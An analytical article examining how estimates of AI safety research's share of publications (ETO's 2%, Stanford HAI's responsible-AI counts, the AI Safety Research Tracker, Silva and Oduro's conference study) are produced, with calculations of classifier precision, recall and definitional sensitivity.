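Adding interpretab\* brings in two papers, and whether that improves the search depends on the definition of safety. Under the broad definition, which includes explainability, both papers belong, and the only mistake among the five papers found is the one on medical scans. Under the narrow definition, the paper on the language model may belong, but the one on hospital readmissions does not, so at most one of the five is correct. The paper on reward flaws is about misalignment and belongs under either definition, but none of the three queries finds it.

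### Why a review can't give the size of the field

Systematic reviews like Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's are designed to describe what a body of research contains. Because people read the papers, a review can show which risks researchers study and which methods they use, in far more detail than a keyword count. It can also show that a particular kind of work exists.

To estimate the size of the field from a review, divide the number of papers it kept by its recall, which is the share of all eligible papers that it found. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh kept 383 papers. If that was half of all the papers that met their criteria, there were 766 in total. If it was a tenth, there were 3,830. They do not estimate recall, which would require a separate sample of papers gathered without the same keywords.

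The number of papers in a review also depends on how many the reviewers have time to read. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review of research on giving AI systems human values, began with 128 papers and added 44 from their reference lists. The reviewers did not search the reference lists of those 44 because they wanted to keep the project to a "reasonable scope". A second round of screening cut the total from 172 to 85, which they analysed in full.

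Reviews also don't usually provide a denominator. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do not report how many AI papers the two databases held, so their count of 383 can't be turned into a share of AI research. ETO's count of American safety articles alone is about 31 times as high. The two counts cover different years and use different definitions, but a gap this large comes mostly from the projects' different aims.

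### Responsible AI papers at six conferences

Stanford HAI's AI Index uses keywords to search a much smaller set of papers, those accepted at six conferences. Four of the conferences (AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) cover AI or machine learning in general. The other two are AIES (AI, ethics and society) and FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency).

Stanford HAI uses a list of keywords for each of four subtopics. People check the papers that match the most ambiguous terms, such as "bias", and a language model screens the rest by title and abstract. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) also uses a language model to check keyword matches, starting from 114 safety terms. These checks remove false matches but can't recover papers that the keywords missed.

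In 2025 the six conferences accepted 1,521 responsible-AI papers, 19% more than in 2024.

| Subtopic | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | 521 | 641 | 23% |
| Fairness and bias | 408 | 462 | 13% |
| Transparency and explainability | 355 | 405 | 14% |
| Privacy and data governance | 186 | 248 | 33% |
| **All papers, each counted once** | **1,278** | **1,521** | **19%** |

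The subtopic counts for 2025 add up to 1,756, which is more than the number of papers, because one paper can belong to several subtopics. Stanford HAI describes security and safety as the fastest-growing subtopic. That subtopic gained the most papers, but privacy grew by a larger percentage.

The total has more than quadrupled from 329 in 2019. But responsible AI's share of accepted papers at the four general conferences has stayed around 8% over the same period, apart from a temporary rise at AAAI to about 13% in 2024. Most of the growth therefore comes from the conferences accepting more papers overall.

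The count probably misses some relevant work. Only 67% of the papers at FAccT and 55% of those at AIES counted as responsible AI, although both conferences are devoted to the social effects of AI. Some of the remaining papers may be about topics outside the four subtopics, such as legal liability, and others probably use words that aren't on the keyword lists.

The figures by country may also be unreliable. The number of papers from the United States fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while China's rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI considers this consistent with China's lead in AI publications overall. Still, it would be strange for American output to halve in a year when the total grew by 19%, and a change in how affiliations are recorded may partly explain the drop.

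"Responsible AI" is also a different category from safety. Stanford HAI uses the term for practices meant to ensure that AI systems are safe, fair and beneficial and work as intended. Its full framework includes privacy, environmental sustainability and people's right to challenge a decision, none of which is central to either definition of safety. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) uses a definition close to the narrow one. It treats work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety research, and puts discrimination and privacy in a separate category, AI ethics.

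The next table shows how some typical papers would fare under each definition and under Stanford HAI's keywords.

| Subject of the paper | Broad safety | Narrow safety | Matches a responsible-AI keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination in loan scoring | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keeping an image classifier accurate in bad weather | Yes | No | No |
| Protecting hospital records with differential privacy | No | No | Yes |
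| Fraud detection at a bank | No | No | Yes, though the language model may reject it |
| Language models that pursue unintended aims | Yes | Yes | Only if it also uses a listed term, such as "safety" |

None of the four keyword lists includes "alignment" or "robustness". "Safety" is on the security list, along with "cybersecurity", "attacks" and "fraud detection". Even the count of 641 papers on security and safety therefore includes work that has little to do with misalignment, and misses papers on misalignment that use none of the listed terms.

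## Where does the figure of 2% come from?

The figure of 2% comes from software that imitates people applying a written definition of AI safety. For AI as a whole, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) could train a classifier on the subject labels that researchers choose on arXiv. But AI safety has no authoritative journal, and none of the leading repositories has a category for it, as ETO explains in a note on its definition. ETO's staff therefore had to write a definition and label examples themselves. The results appear in the Research Almanac, which ETO launched in May 2023.

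### What the definition covers

The Emerging Technology Observatory defines safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do their intended job, with few harmful side effects, once people use them in the real world. A system can do well in the laboratory and still fail after deployment, because the data or the task has changed or because someone feeds it malicious inputs. The definition therefore covers robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, and the testing and monitoring of systems in use. It also covers measures outside the system itself, such as user training and better working practices for developers.

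Safety has to be an article's main subject, and the connection has to be direct. A short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated paper isn't enough. The table shows how the rules apply to some typical subjects, several of which are ETO's own examples.

| Subject of the article | Counts as safety? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A method for making an AI system follow utilitarian values | Probably | Directly about how a deployed system behaves |
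| An argument that utilitarianism is the right ethical theory for AI | Probably not | Only indirectly relevant |
| Racial bias in a credit-scoring model | Yes | Unwanted bias |
| A training method that makes models more accurate in general | Probably not | Only indirectly relevant |
| Machine learning that protects private data | Usually not | Rarely affects how well or how safely the system performs |
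| Using AI to detect intruders in a computer network | No | AI is the tool, not the source of the danger |
| How widespread use of AI might destabilise governments | No | The side effect is too indirect |
| A list of open problems in AI alignment | No | Research agendas don't count |
| A count of AI safety papers | No | Studies of the field don't count |

Most policy research is also excluded, because it usually deals with incentives for others to build safe systems rather than how to build them. Work on AI governance can still qualify if it affects how a system performs in use, so the boundary is hard to define. When an article's subject or relevance is unclear, the labellers don't count it.

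The word "intended" causes a further problem because few papers state what a system's makers intended. The labellers assume that nobody intends something a reasonable outsider would condemn. Under that assumption, a self-driving car that kills someone has failed at its intended job, and so has a credit model that illegally discriminates.

ETO calls the definition broad by design, and it is much broader than one limited to misalignment and catastrophic risk. But it leaves out some work that people worried about catastrophic risk would consider central, such as research agendas and most policy research. Misuse is on neither the list of included topics nor the list of excluded ones.

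### How the classifier learned the definition

To find articles to label, ETO gathered AI articles from its database and recent papers from conferences, workshops and code repositories with some connection to safety. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 of them and marked each one as safety research or not.

Some of the 75% agreement between these labels and those of other CSET researchers is due to chance. If both groups marked 31% of the articles as safety, roughly the share that the classifier's test scores imply, they would agree 57% of the time even if they chose those articles at random. The observed 75% is only about two fifths of the way from 57% to perfect agreement. People using the same written definition often disagreed about which articles met it.

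A set of 2,806 labelled articles is small for training a classifier, and labelling more would have taken a lot of staff time. ETO instead used weak supervision, which replaces careful labels with a much larger number of rough ones. Its staff added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles and split the combined collection into 15% for writing rules, 15% for testing and 70% for training.

They then settled on 83 rules, known as labelling functions. Each rule either abstains or votes on whether an article is about safety. Sixty-nine of them look for words or patterns in the title, abstract or venue, or check whether the publication year falls in a certain range. The other 14 depend on which group of similarly worded articles the article belongs to. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, each rule had to reach at least 74% precision on the articles set aside for writing rules.

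A hypothetical abstract might describe fooling a road-sign detector with stickers and report a record score on a benchmark. A rule that searches for "adversarial" would vote for safety. Another might vote against because of the record score, which ETO regards as a sign that a paper is less likely to qualify. Most of the other rules would abstain. In practice, about five rules voted on the average article, at least one voted on 99% of articles, and the rules conflicted on about 10%.

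Software then combines the votes into a single "weak" label for each article, usually by giving more weight to the rules that seem more reliable. If five rules are each right 74% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a simple majority vote is right 89% of the time. In practice, the majority is right less often, because rules that look for similar words tend to make the same mistakes.

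Finally, ETO trained a logistic regression on the weak labels. The rules had already labelled the articles, but the model can also pick up words that no rule mentions, if they often appear in articles that the rules label as safety. ETO then ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in its database.

Using publication year could distort the growth figures. If a rule treats recent articles as more likely to be about safety, two articles with nearly the same text could get different weak labels because one is from 2018 and the other from 2023. The classifier could then learn to associate the vocabulary of recent papers with safety, and the count would grow faster than the research. ETO doesn't report how many rules used the year or whether those rules favored newer or older articles, so the size of the effect is unknown.

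The classifier's age may also make it miss a larger share of recent papers. ETO's log of major changes lists several updates to other parts of the system since the Almanac's launch, but none to the safety classifier. Safety research on chatbots has grown a great deal since then, and some of its vocabulary was rare when the staff wrote their rules.

The safety classifier also runs only on articles that another classifier has already identified as AI, according to ETO's documentation for a related dataset. If that first classifier finds 87% of AI articles, as CSET's did in a test on arXiv papers, and the safety classifier finds 80% of the safety articles among them, together they find about 70% of safety articles. The share may be lower for papers on safety training for users, or on how people work with AI systems, because these look less like typical AI papers.

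### Results from three editions

The first version of the figure to attract wide attention appeared in April 2024 in *The state of global AI safety research*, a report from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) that covered 2017 to 2022. A year later, ETO published an update covering 2018 to 2023, and the Almanac now covers 2019 to 2024.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
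| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 (calculated) |
| Share of AI research | 2% | about 2% | about 3% (calculated) |
| Growth from first year to last | 315% | 312% | |
| Articles with an American affiliation | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| Articles with a Chinese affiliation | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| American share of the most-cited tenth | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| Chinese share of the most-cited tenth | 20% | 18% | 16% |

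The two calculated figures come from the country tables. The Emerging Technology Observatory's page on AI safety lists 11,829 American articles, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 in all. The Chinese figures imply the same total. On the Observatory's page for AI as a whole, China's 459,932 articles are 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million. Dividing the safety total by the AI total gives 3.0%. Rounding in the published percentages could move that to 2.9% or 3.2%, but not to 2%.

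Each share is a six-year average, so it doesn't show how the share changed during that time. If safety articles grew at a steady rate from 2018 to 2023, a 312% rise means about 3,300 articles in the first year and 13,600 in the last. If AI research as a whole doubled over the same period, safety's share rose from about 1.3% to 2.6%. Steady growth is a simplification, since ETO reports an especially large jump in 2023.

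The count for the last years covered by each edition is probably too low. ETO warns that its data for the most recent two years may be substantially incomplete, because databases take time to add new publications. That would make growth look slower than it was, while the rules based on publication year may make it look faster.

ETO also found that safety articles receive more citations on average than AI articles in general (28 against 16 in the update). A few heavily cited papers can raise an average a lot, and the classifier's errors could also affect the comparison, so this doesn't show that a typical safety paper is more influential.

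### How many of the selected papers are about safety?

The precision of 73.1% applies only to the test articles, and the scores ETO published show that those articles were very different from AI research as a whole. We therefore can't conclude from that figure that about a quarter of the 45,000 articles are not about safety.

The classifier's F1 score for safety articles was 76.3%. ETO also gives a macro-averaged F1 of 82.5%, which is the simple average of the scores for safety articles and for all other articles. The F1 for the other articles must therefore be 2 × 82.5% − 76.3% = 88.7%. Only one mix of articles fits all of these scores. The next table shows that mix, scaled to 1,000 articles. ETO did not publish these counts, which are calculated from its scores.

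| | Truly about safety | Not about safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 246 | 91 | 337 |
| Not selected | 62 | 601 | 663 |
| Total | 308 | 692 | 1,000 |

About 31% of the test articles were about safety, and the classifier wrongly selected 91 of the 692 that were not, a false positive rate of 13%. At that rate, it would wrongly select well over 200,000 of the 1.84 million AI articles in the current edition. It selected about 56,000 in total, so its false positive rate on AI research in general must be far lower, at most about 3%.

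This is probably because ETO chose to label articles that might be about safety. Many of the ones that weren't must have been close calls, such as a paper that mentions robustness but is mostly about accuracy. A typical AI paper, like one on detecting crop disease from photographs, is much easier to reject.

A lower false positive rate doesn't mean higher precision, though, because safety papers are also much rarer outside the test set. Suppose 1% of AI papers are about safety, the classifier finds 80% of them, and its false positive rate is 1.2%. Out of a million AI papers, 10,000 are about safety. The classifier finds 8,000 of those and wrongly selects 11,880 others. It selects 19,880 papers in all, about 2% of the million, and about 60% of them aren't about safety.

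The same calculation works for other true shares. If recall is 80% and the classifier selects 2% of AI papers, then:

| True share of safety papers | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.6% | 20% |
| 1.0% | 1.2% | 40% |
| 1.5% | 0.8% | 60% |
| 2.0% | 0.4% | 80% |
| 2.5% | 0% | 100% |

Every row in the table is consistent with the published 2%. A difference of 1.6 percentage points in the false positive rate, which would be hard to notice in an ordinary test, changes the implied true share by a factor of five. If recall is also lower outside the test set, the true share could be higher than any in the table, as much as 3.3% at a recall of 60%.

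The test set was probably also small. If ETO split its 2,806 labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest, the test set held about 420 of them, including about 130 on safety. With so few articles, the true precision and recall on articles of this kind could each be about 7 percentage points higher or lower than the published figures.

The scores also imply that the classifier matched the staff's labels on about 85% of the test articles, while CSET's other researchers matched them on 75% of the articles they checked. The two sets of articles may differ in difficulty, but software built from the staff's own rules would be expected to match their labels better than other people did. The precision and recall therefore measure agreement with one team, and another team using the same definition might have given the classifier lower scores.

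ETO acknowledges that the classifier produces false positives and that its figures are estimates. It publishes the classifier's decision for each AI article in OpenAlex, so other researchers could check how many of the selected articles are false positives. Reading a random sample of about 400 selected articles would give the precision to within 5 percentage points. Estimating recall would take far more work. If 1% of AI papers are about safety and the classifier misses a fifth of them, only about one in 500 of the papers it rejects is about safety, so someone would have to read 5,000 rejected papers to find ten.

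### Changing the denominator

If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, there were about 2.25 million AI articles from 2018 to 2023, or 375,000 a year. But any share from 1.5% to 2.5% rounds to 2%, so the total could be anywhere from 1.8 million to 3 million.

The current pages imply 1.84 million AI articles for 2019 to 2024. That should be more than in the period the earlier edition covered, because the new period drops a year with fewer articles and adds one with more. Either the earlier share was close to 2.5%, or ETO's total for AI fell between editions.

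It could well have shrunk, because the data sources have changed over the years. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a 2022 study that used an earlier version of the corpus, lists six sources. Only two, arXiv and the machine-learning site Papers with Code, are among the five that ETO uses now. ETO also updated its sources in October 2025, between the second and third editions. Safety's share can therefore change even if nobody publishes anything new.

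The share is higher if the total number of AI publications comes from Stanford HAI's AI Index, which counts only those in computer science. Its total is 1.1 to 1.2 million for 2018 to 2023 and 1.2 to 1.3 million for 2019 to 2024. The ranges reflect different ways of estimating the years for which the AI Index gives no exact figure.

| Period | Safety articles | Source of the AI total | AI articles | Safety's share |
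|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | ETO, implied by its 2% | 2.25 million | 2% |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | Stanford HAI | 1.1–1.2 million | 3.8–4.1% |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 | ETO, current pages | 1.84 million | 3.0% |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 | Stanford HAI | 1.2–1.3 million | 4.3–4.7% |

The shares based on Stanford HAI's totals are too high, because ETO's safety articles come from every discipline. But these shares show that taking the two counts from different sources can roughly double the result.

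The worldwide share also depends on which countries publish most. In the current edition, safety makes up 4.5% of American AI articles and 3.9% of German ones, but 1.5% of Chinese and 1.2% of Indian ones. China and India together account for about a third of all AI articles, and their output has grown much faster than America's. If their share of AI research keeps rising, that will lower the worldwide figure even if safety's share stays the same in every country.

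### Why did the American share fall?

The American share of safety articles fell from 30% to 21% between the second and third editions. Both editions cover 2019 to 2023, so the drop would have to come from replacing 2018 with 2024.

That isn't possible if the data stayed the same. In the second edition, 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had an American affiliation. About 3,300 of the 45,000 were from 2018. If 40% of those were American, as in the first edition, about 12,200 American articles remain for 2019 to 2023. But the current page lists 11,829 for 2019 to 2024, which would make the count for 2024 negative. Even with the most favourable rounding, and if half of the 2018 articles were American, only a few hundred would be left for 2024.

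The worldwide total does not have this problem. Subtracting 3,300 from 45,000 and adding about 14,000 for 2024 gives the current total of 56,000, and 14,000 is close to the estimate for 2023. So the articles seem to have stayed in the database, while many lost their American label.

In October 2025, ETO replaced the software that matches organisation names on papers to known institutions and their countries. ETO describes the new affiliation data as more accurate, so the old data may have credited the United States with papers it had no part in. The new software may also leave more papers without a country. ETO still counts these papers in the worldwide total, which lowers every country's share.

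Some safety articles appear to be missing country labels. The ten leading countries' safety articles add up to about 56% of the worldwide total, even with joint papers counted more than once. At least 44% of safety articles therefore come only from other countries or have no known country. For AI research as a whole, the same calculation gives at least 30%. It would be odd for the leading countries to have a so much smaller share of safety research than of AI research, so missing data probably explains much of the difference.

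The rankings of organisations also changed. In the second edition, Google was first and Tsinghua University was the only institution outside the United States in the top ten. In the third, Carnegie Mellon is first, Tsinghua second, the Chinese Academy of Sciences third and Google seventh. Google's rank depends especially on how software matches names, because ETO doesn't combine a company's divisions under the parent company, so a paper from "Google Research" may or may not count for Google.

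Some of the decline in the American share is probably real. Within the current edition, which uses one method throughout, American safety articles grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024, while Chinese ones grew by 365% and Indian ones by 1,481%, from a very low base. But the 9-point fall between editions does not measure that decline. The earlier fall, from 40% to 30%, is also doubtful. The worldwide total rose by about 15,000 between those editions, while the American count rose by only about 1,500.

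### How the figure spread

The news outlet Semafor first reported the 2% figure, in an exclusive in April 2024. It also reported that safety made up 5% of the 172,621 AI papers with American authors from 2017 to 2021, and only 1% of Chinese ones. Semafor noted that ETO had used a broad definition, and that CSET had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder that takes AI risk seriously. The funding is relevant, but a broad definition increases safety's share, which would work against anyone trying to make the field look neglected.

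Semafor's columnist thought the number could support either side. Two percent sounds small, but someone who thinks the risks are exaggerated could say that 30,000 papers is a lot for such a new technology, and ask how many papers on car safety came out before the Model T. Other outlets mostly repeated the percentage. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* did report that the yearly number of papers had risen from around 1,800 to over 7,000, but still called safety a peripheral issue.

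The most common version in policy debates, "1–3%", comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. Its 25 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited AI researchers. The paper cites two sources for the range: the Almanac's safety page, as of February 2024, and CSET's 2022 study. The CSET study looked at groups of papers that cite one another, covering only robustness, interpretability and reward learning (teaching a system what its goal should be). It treats safety as mainly technical research and warns that these three areas don't cover the whole field. The two sources used different methods and definitions.

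The paper doesn't explain how the range follows from them. Still, a range summarizes the evidence better than a single figure, and this one is close to what the error calculation allows. A broad count also suits the paper fairly well, because its list of neglected research includes robustness, interpretability and reducing bias.

Others have repeated the figure without its caveats. In *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, a press release timed for the AI summit in Seoul, the University of Oxford told governments that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications concern safety. It gave no definition, source or period. A reader could easily take "safety" to mean research on the extreme risks that the rest of the release describes. But the prominent groups of safety papers that the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found included work on gender bias, algorithmic fairness and explainable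 machine learning, so research on extreme risks alone must be a smaller share than the one ETO reports.

Both the paper and the press release also call on companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The 1–3% figure is a share of papers, and neither document gives the share of money that goes to safety now, so the two figures don't show that spending would have to rise tenfold or more.

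## How much of the work at leading conferences concerns safety?

In 2025, about 6% of papers at leading AI conferences were about safety in a fairly narrow sense, up from less than 1% in 2020. Two counts from 2026 agree on this, the AI Safety Research Tracker (the LessWrong study behind the 8.3% figure for 2026) and Silva and Oduro's study of ten conferences. In both, a language model read the title and abstract of every paper.

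### How does a language model classify a paper?

The Emerging Technology Observatory's staff had to label 2,806 articles to train their classifier, but a language model can sort papers without labelled examples. The analyst writes a prompt that defines each category, and a program sends it to the model with each paper's title and abstract. The model returns a category and usually a short reason.

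Silva and Oduro used four categories: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explainability, and general machine learning. They prompted the model to pick the category that matched each paper's main focus, and gave it rules for borderline cases. The table shows how those rules apply to some invented papers.

| Subject of the paper | Category |
|---|---|
| Stickers that fool a road-sign detector | Reliability |
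| Prompts that trick a chatbot into giving dangerous advice | Safety |
| How a very small language model represents facts | Safety |
| Explaining a loan decision to the applicant | Ethics |
| Extracting private training data from a language model | Safety |
| Training a model without exposing private data | Ethics |
| Racial stereotypes in a chatbot's answers | Ethics, unless the paper treats them mainly as a safety problem |

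The Observatory's definition would count the road-sign paper as safety research, because it includes robustness in any AI system. Silva and Oduro call the definitions their main design decision, since their models don't learn from data what counts as safety. A different definition in the prompt might have produced a very different count.

*Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts* (Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this effect can be by giving three language models the same texts with competing definitions of six concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. As a control, the researchers reworded some definitions without changing what they required. For every concept and every model, switching to another definition changed more labels on average than rewording one. The share of texts labelled as protests ranged from 5.5%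 to 72.0%, depending on the definition and the model. One definition of protest requires at least 50 participants, while another requires only three. The range would probably be narrower for ordinary news, because the researchers deliberately included many borderline cases.

The effect of changing a definition is easy to overlook when the category is rare. Hardly any of the 600 texts in the hate-speech sample were hate speech under any definition, and switching definitions changed only 3.4% of the labels from Google's Gemma model. But the share that Gemma labelled as hate speech ranged from 0.3% to 2.8%, a ninefold difference. Safety papers were about as rare at the big conferences until 2023, so two definitions of safety could agree on almost every paper and still produce very different counts.

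A model may also rely on a category's name more than on its definition. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this by shuffling definitions, so that a label such as "rally" was paired with the definition of another kind of event. On news reports of American protests, their main model applied the labels' original meanings 55.8% of the time and the new definitions only 10.75% of the time. The model was small and older, and the test was extreme because the definitions contradicted the names, whereas the definitions that Mamaev and colleagues compared were all reasonable readings of the name. A written definition can probably change how a model applies a familiar term, but a model told to use "AI safety" in a narrow sense may still include some papers that are about safety in a broader sense.

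Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, which used a broader definition of safety and a different model, from Google. Of 1,882 papers that *Mind the Gap!* labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro put only 27.3% in their own safety category, 31.0% in reliability and 32.1% in general machine learning. The difference in models may explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it, because the two studies agreed on 81.1% of the ethics papers, where their definitions were closer.

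### The AI Safety Research Tracker

The tracker covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
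| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The three conferences have similar shares, so leaving out NeurIPS probably makes little difference to the 2026 figure.

The tracker's 8.3% is much higher than the Observatory's 2%, despite the tracker's narrower definition, mainly because it covers more recent papers. The Observatory's figure is an average for 2018 to 2023. Over roughly the same period, 2019 to 2023, the tracker found 215 safety papers among 22,661, or 0.9%.

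To find out who produced or supported the papers, the tracker's makers searched the full texts for the names of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and had a language model check whether each name was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers they could retrieve, or 16%, came from or were supported by a tracked organisation or funder.

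In 2019, five of the nine papers had a link to a dedicated safety organisation, but nine papers are too few for a comparison. About a third of papers from before 2026 had such a link (450 of roughly 1,350). Over all years, the share was about a quarter (600 of some 2,300). The decline therefore looks real, and most of the recent growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. The tracker's list may omit some newer organisations, which would exaggerate the decline.

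The ranking of organisations depends on how the tracker assigns credit. Google DeepMind appears on 107 safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. When the tracker credits only the organisation that led each paper, Google DeepMind has 42, behind the research training programme MATS with 48 and the Canadian institute Mila with 46. A company counts as the leader only if its own researchers led the paper, while MATS gets credit even if the authors only thank it in the acknowledgements. Open Philanthropy is the charitable funder that authors credit most often, in 120 papers, followed by the Long-Term Future Fund in 10.

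### Did safety's share really grow 25-fold?

According to the tracker, safety's share of accepted papers grew about 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but the 2019 share is based on only nine papers. The tracker covers every accepted paper, so there is no sampling error in the usual sense. However, whether a team finishes before the deadline and whether the reviewers like the result are partly luck. The same amount of research could easily have led to six or thirteen accepted papers.

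If papers appear independently of one another at a steady average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. A count of nine then has a 95% range of about 4 to 17, meaning that the underlying average could plausibly be anywhere between those numbers. With n as the 2019 figure, the growth in share is

growth = (999 / 11,979) / (n / 2,701)

This gives a 25-fold increase when n is 9, about 13-fold when n is 17.1 (the upper limit before rounding), and about 55-fold when n is 4.1 (the lower limit). The share clearly grew a lot, but the data don't show whether it grew 13-fold or 55-fold.

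Classification errors add to the uncertainty. If the model wrongly labels one in every 1,000 papers as safety, about three of the nine papers from 2019 would be mistakes, but only about 12 of the 999 from 2026. Without those mistakes, the growth would be about 35-fold.

The 2023 count of 101 papers, with a 95% range of about 82 to 123, is a better starting point. The share grew 5.5-fold from 2023 to 2026, or between about 4.5-fold and 6.7-fold given the uncertainty in the 2023 count.

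Some of the growth may come from a change in what researchers study. Rules like those of Silva and Oduro classify a paper on fooling a chatbot as safety research but one on fooling an image classifier as reliability research. A researcher who switched from image classifiers to chatbots after 2022 would have entered the safety count while working on much the same problem. Stanford HAI's keyword count, which doesn't make this distinction, grew much more slowly. Papers on security and safety at its six conferences rose about fourfold, from 162 in 2019 to 641 in 2025, while the tracker's count rose from 9 to 744.

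### The count at ten conferences

Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences: the tracker's three, three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), three on ethics and society (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO), and AAAI.

Silva and Oduro worked in two stages. First, a DeepSeek model sorted every paper into one of the four categories. It was supposed to put unclear papers under ethics or safety, because the second stage could remove wrongly included papers but not recover missed ones. This stage classified 3,172 papers as safety. In the second stage, a later version of the model rated how central safety was to each: a side note, one of several equal aims, or the main aim. Silva and Oduro dropped the papers where it was only a side note, which left 2,182, or 3.1% of the total. Safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025.

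To check the labels, they ran a sample of papers through Gemma with the same prompts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means the labellers agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. On whether to keep a paper in the first stage, the models agreed 98% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89. On whether ethics or safety was more than a side note, they agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. Both models kept most papers, so they would have agreed about 72% of the time by chance.

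Silva and Oduro point out that kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer is much more common than the other. Gwet's AC1, which handles this better, was 0.79. But the models also differed systematically. DeepSeek kept 77% of the ethics and safety papers from the first stage, while Gemma would have kept about 91%, judging by the published agreement figures, so using Gemma as the judge would have made the final counts noticeably higher.

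One of the two authors then read the abstracts on which the models disagreed. This author agreed with DeepSeek's rating of how central a topic was in 29 of 34 cases, which suggests that Gemma's ratings were too lenient. The evidence is limited because the reader had helped to design the study and looked only at papers where the models differed, so this check could not catch mistakes that both models made.

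The growth rate depends heavily on the strictness of the second stage, where agreement between the two models was lowest. In every year, safety's share after the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share. Silva and Oduro conclude that the lenient first stage didn't create the trend, and the increase in percentage points is about the same either way. But adding 1.5 points to both ends changes a 13-fold rise, from 0.5% to 6.4%, into a fourfold one, from 2.0% to 7.9%.

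### Do the two counts confirm each other?

The table compares safety's share in the two counts. Silva and Oduro don't give separate numbers for 2021 and 2022, so the table combines those years, with figures found by subtracting the other years' papers from their total.

| Year | Tracker, three conferences | Silva and Oduro, ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 0.8% | 0.7% |
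| 2023 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

The shares never differ by more than 0.3 percentage points, but the two counts are far from independent. About 59% of the papers in the larger study come from the tracker's three conferences. Both teams used DeepSeek models, so if these models tend to misclassify some kind of paper as safety research, both counts probably contain the same error. The definitions are also similar. The four categories have nearly the same names in both studies, and all 17 of the tracker's subfields are among the 19 that Silva and Oduro use.

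The check with Gemma makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to DeepSeek, at least for the larger study. It can't test the definition, because both models used the same one. The tracker's makers publish their prompts and the model's reason for each label, but they don't report error rates in their write-up.

The two studies have similar totals for 2020 but seem to have counted partly different papers as safety research. The tracker's largest subfield from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to make a system fail. In the other study, more than half of the 34 safety papers from 2020 were about understanding how models work. Silva and Oduro put attacks on image classifiers under reliability, which probably explains much of the difference.

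Small differences between the 2020 estimates also have a large effect on measured growth. The tracker and the other study report similar shares for safety in every year, but from 2020 to 2025 the share grew about 8.6-fold in the tracker and 13-fold in the other study.

The agreement makes a simple mistake, such as a faulty script, less likely. A stronger test would be to match the roughly 40,000 papers that appear in both studies and count how often their labels agree. People who had no part in either study could then label a sample of those papers.

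### Should racial harm count as safety?

Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition because AI companies use it, though they are critical of it. Many leading companies have published safety frameworks, which list the dangers that would make them add safeguards or stop work on a model. These frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discrimination.

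Silva and Oduro draw on the Jamaican theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that modern Western thought treats white, middle-class men as if they were all of humanity. They argue that the people who define AI safety similarly decide whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They found 254 papers that focus on race, only three of which describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none names Black communities.

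One objection is that the result follows from the rules, since the prompt sends most papers on social bias to the ethics category. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and say they rely on measures that don't depend on the category. But the number of safety papers that mention race does partly depend on it, because a paper that discussed race at length would usually have been put in ethics. The vocabulary figure is better evidence, since it includes race-focused papers from both categories.

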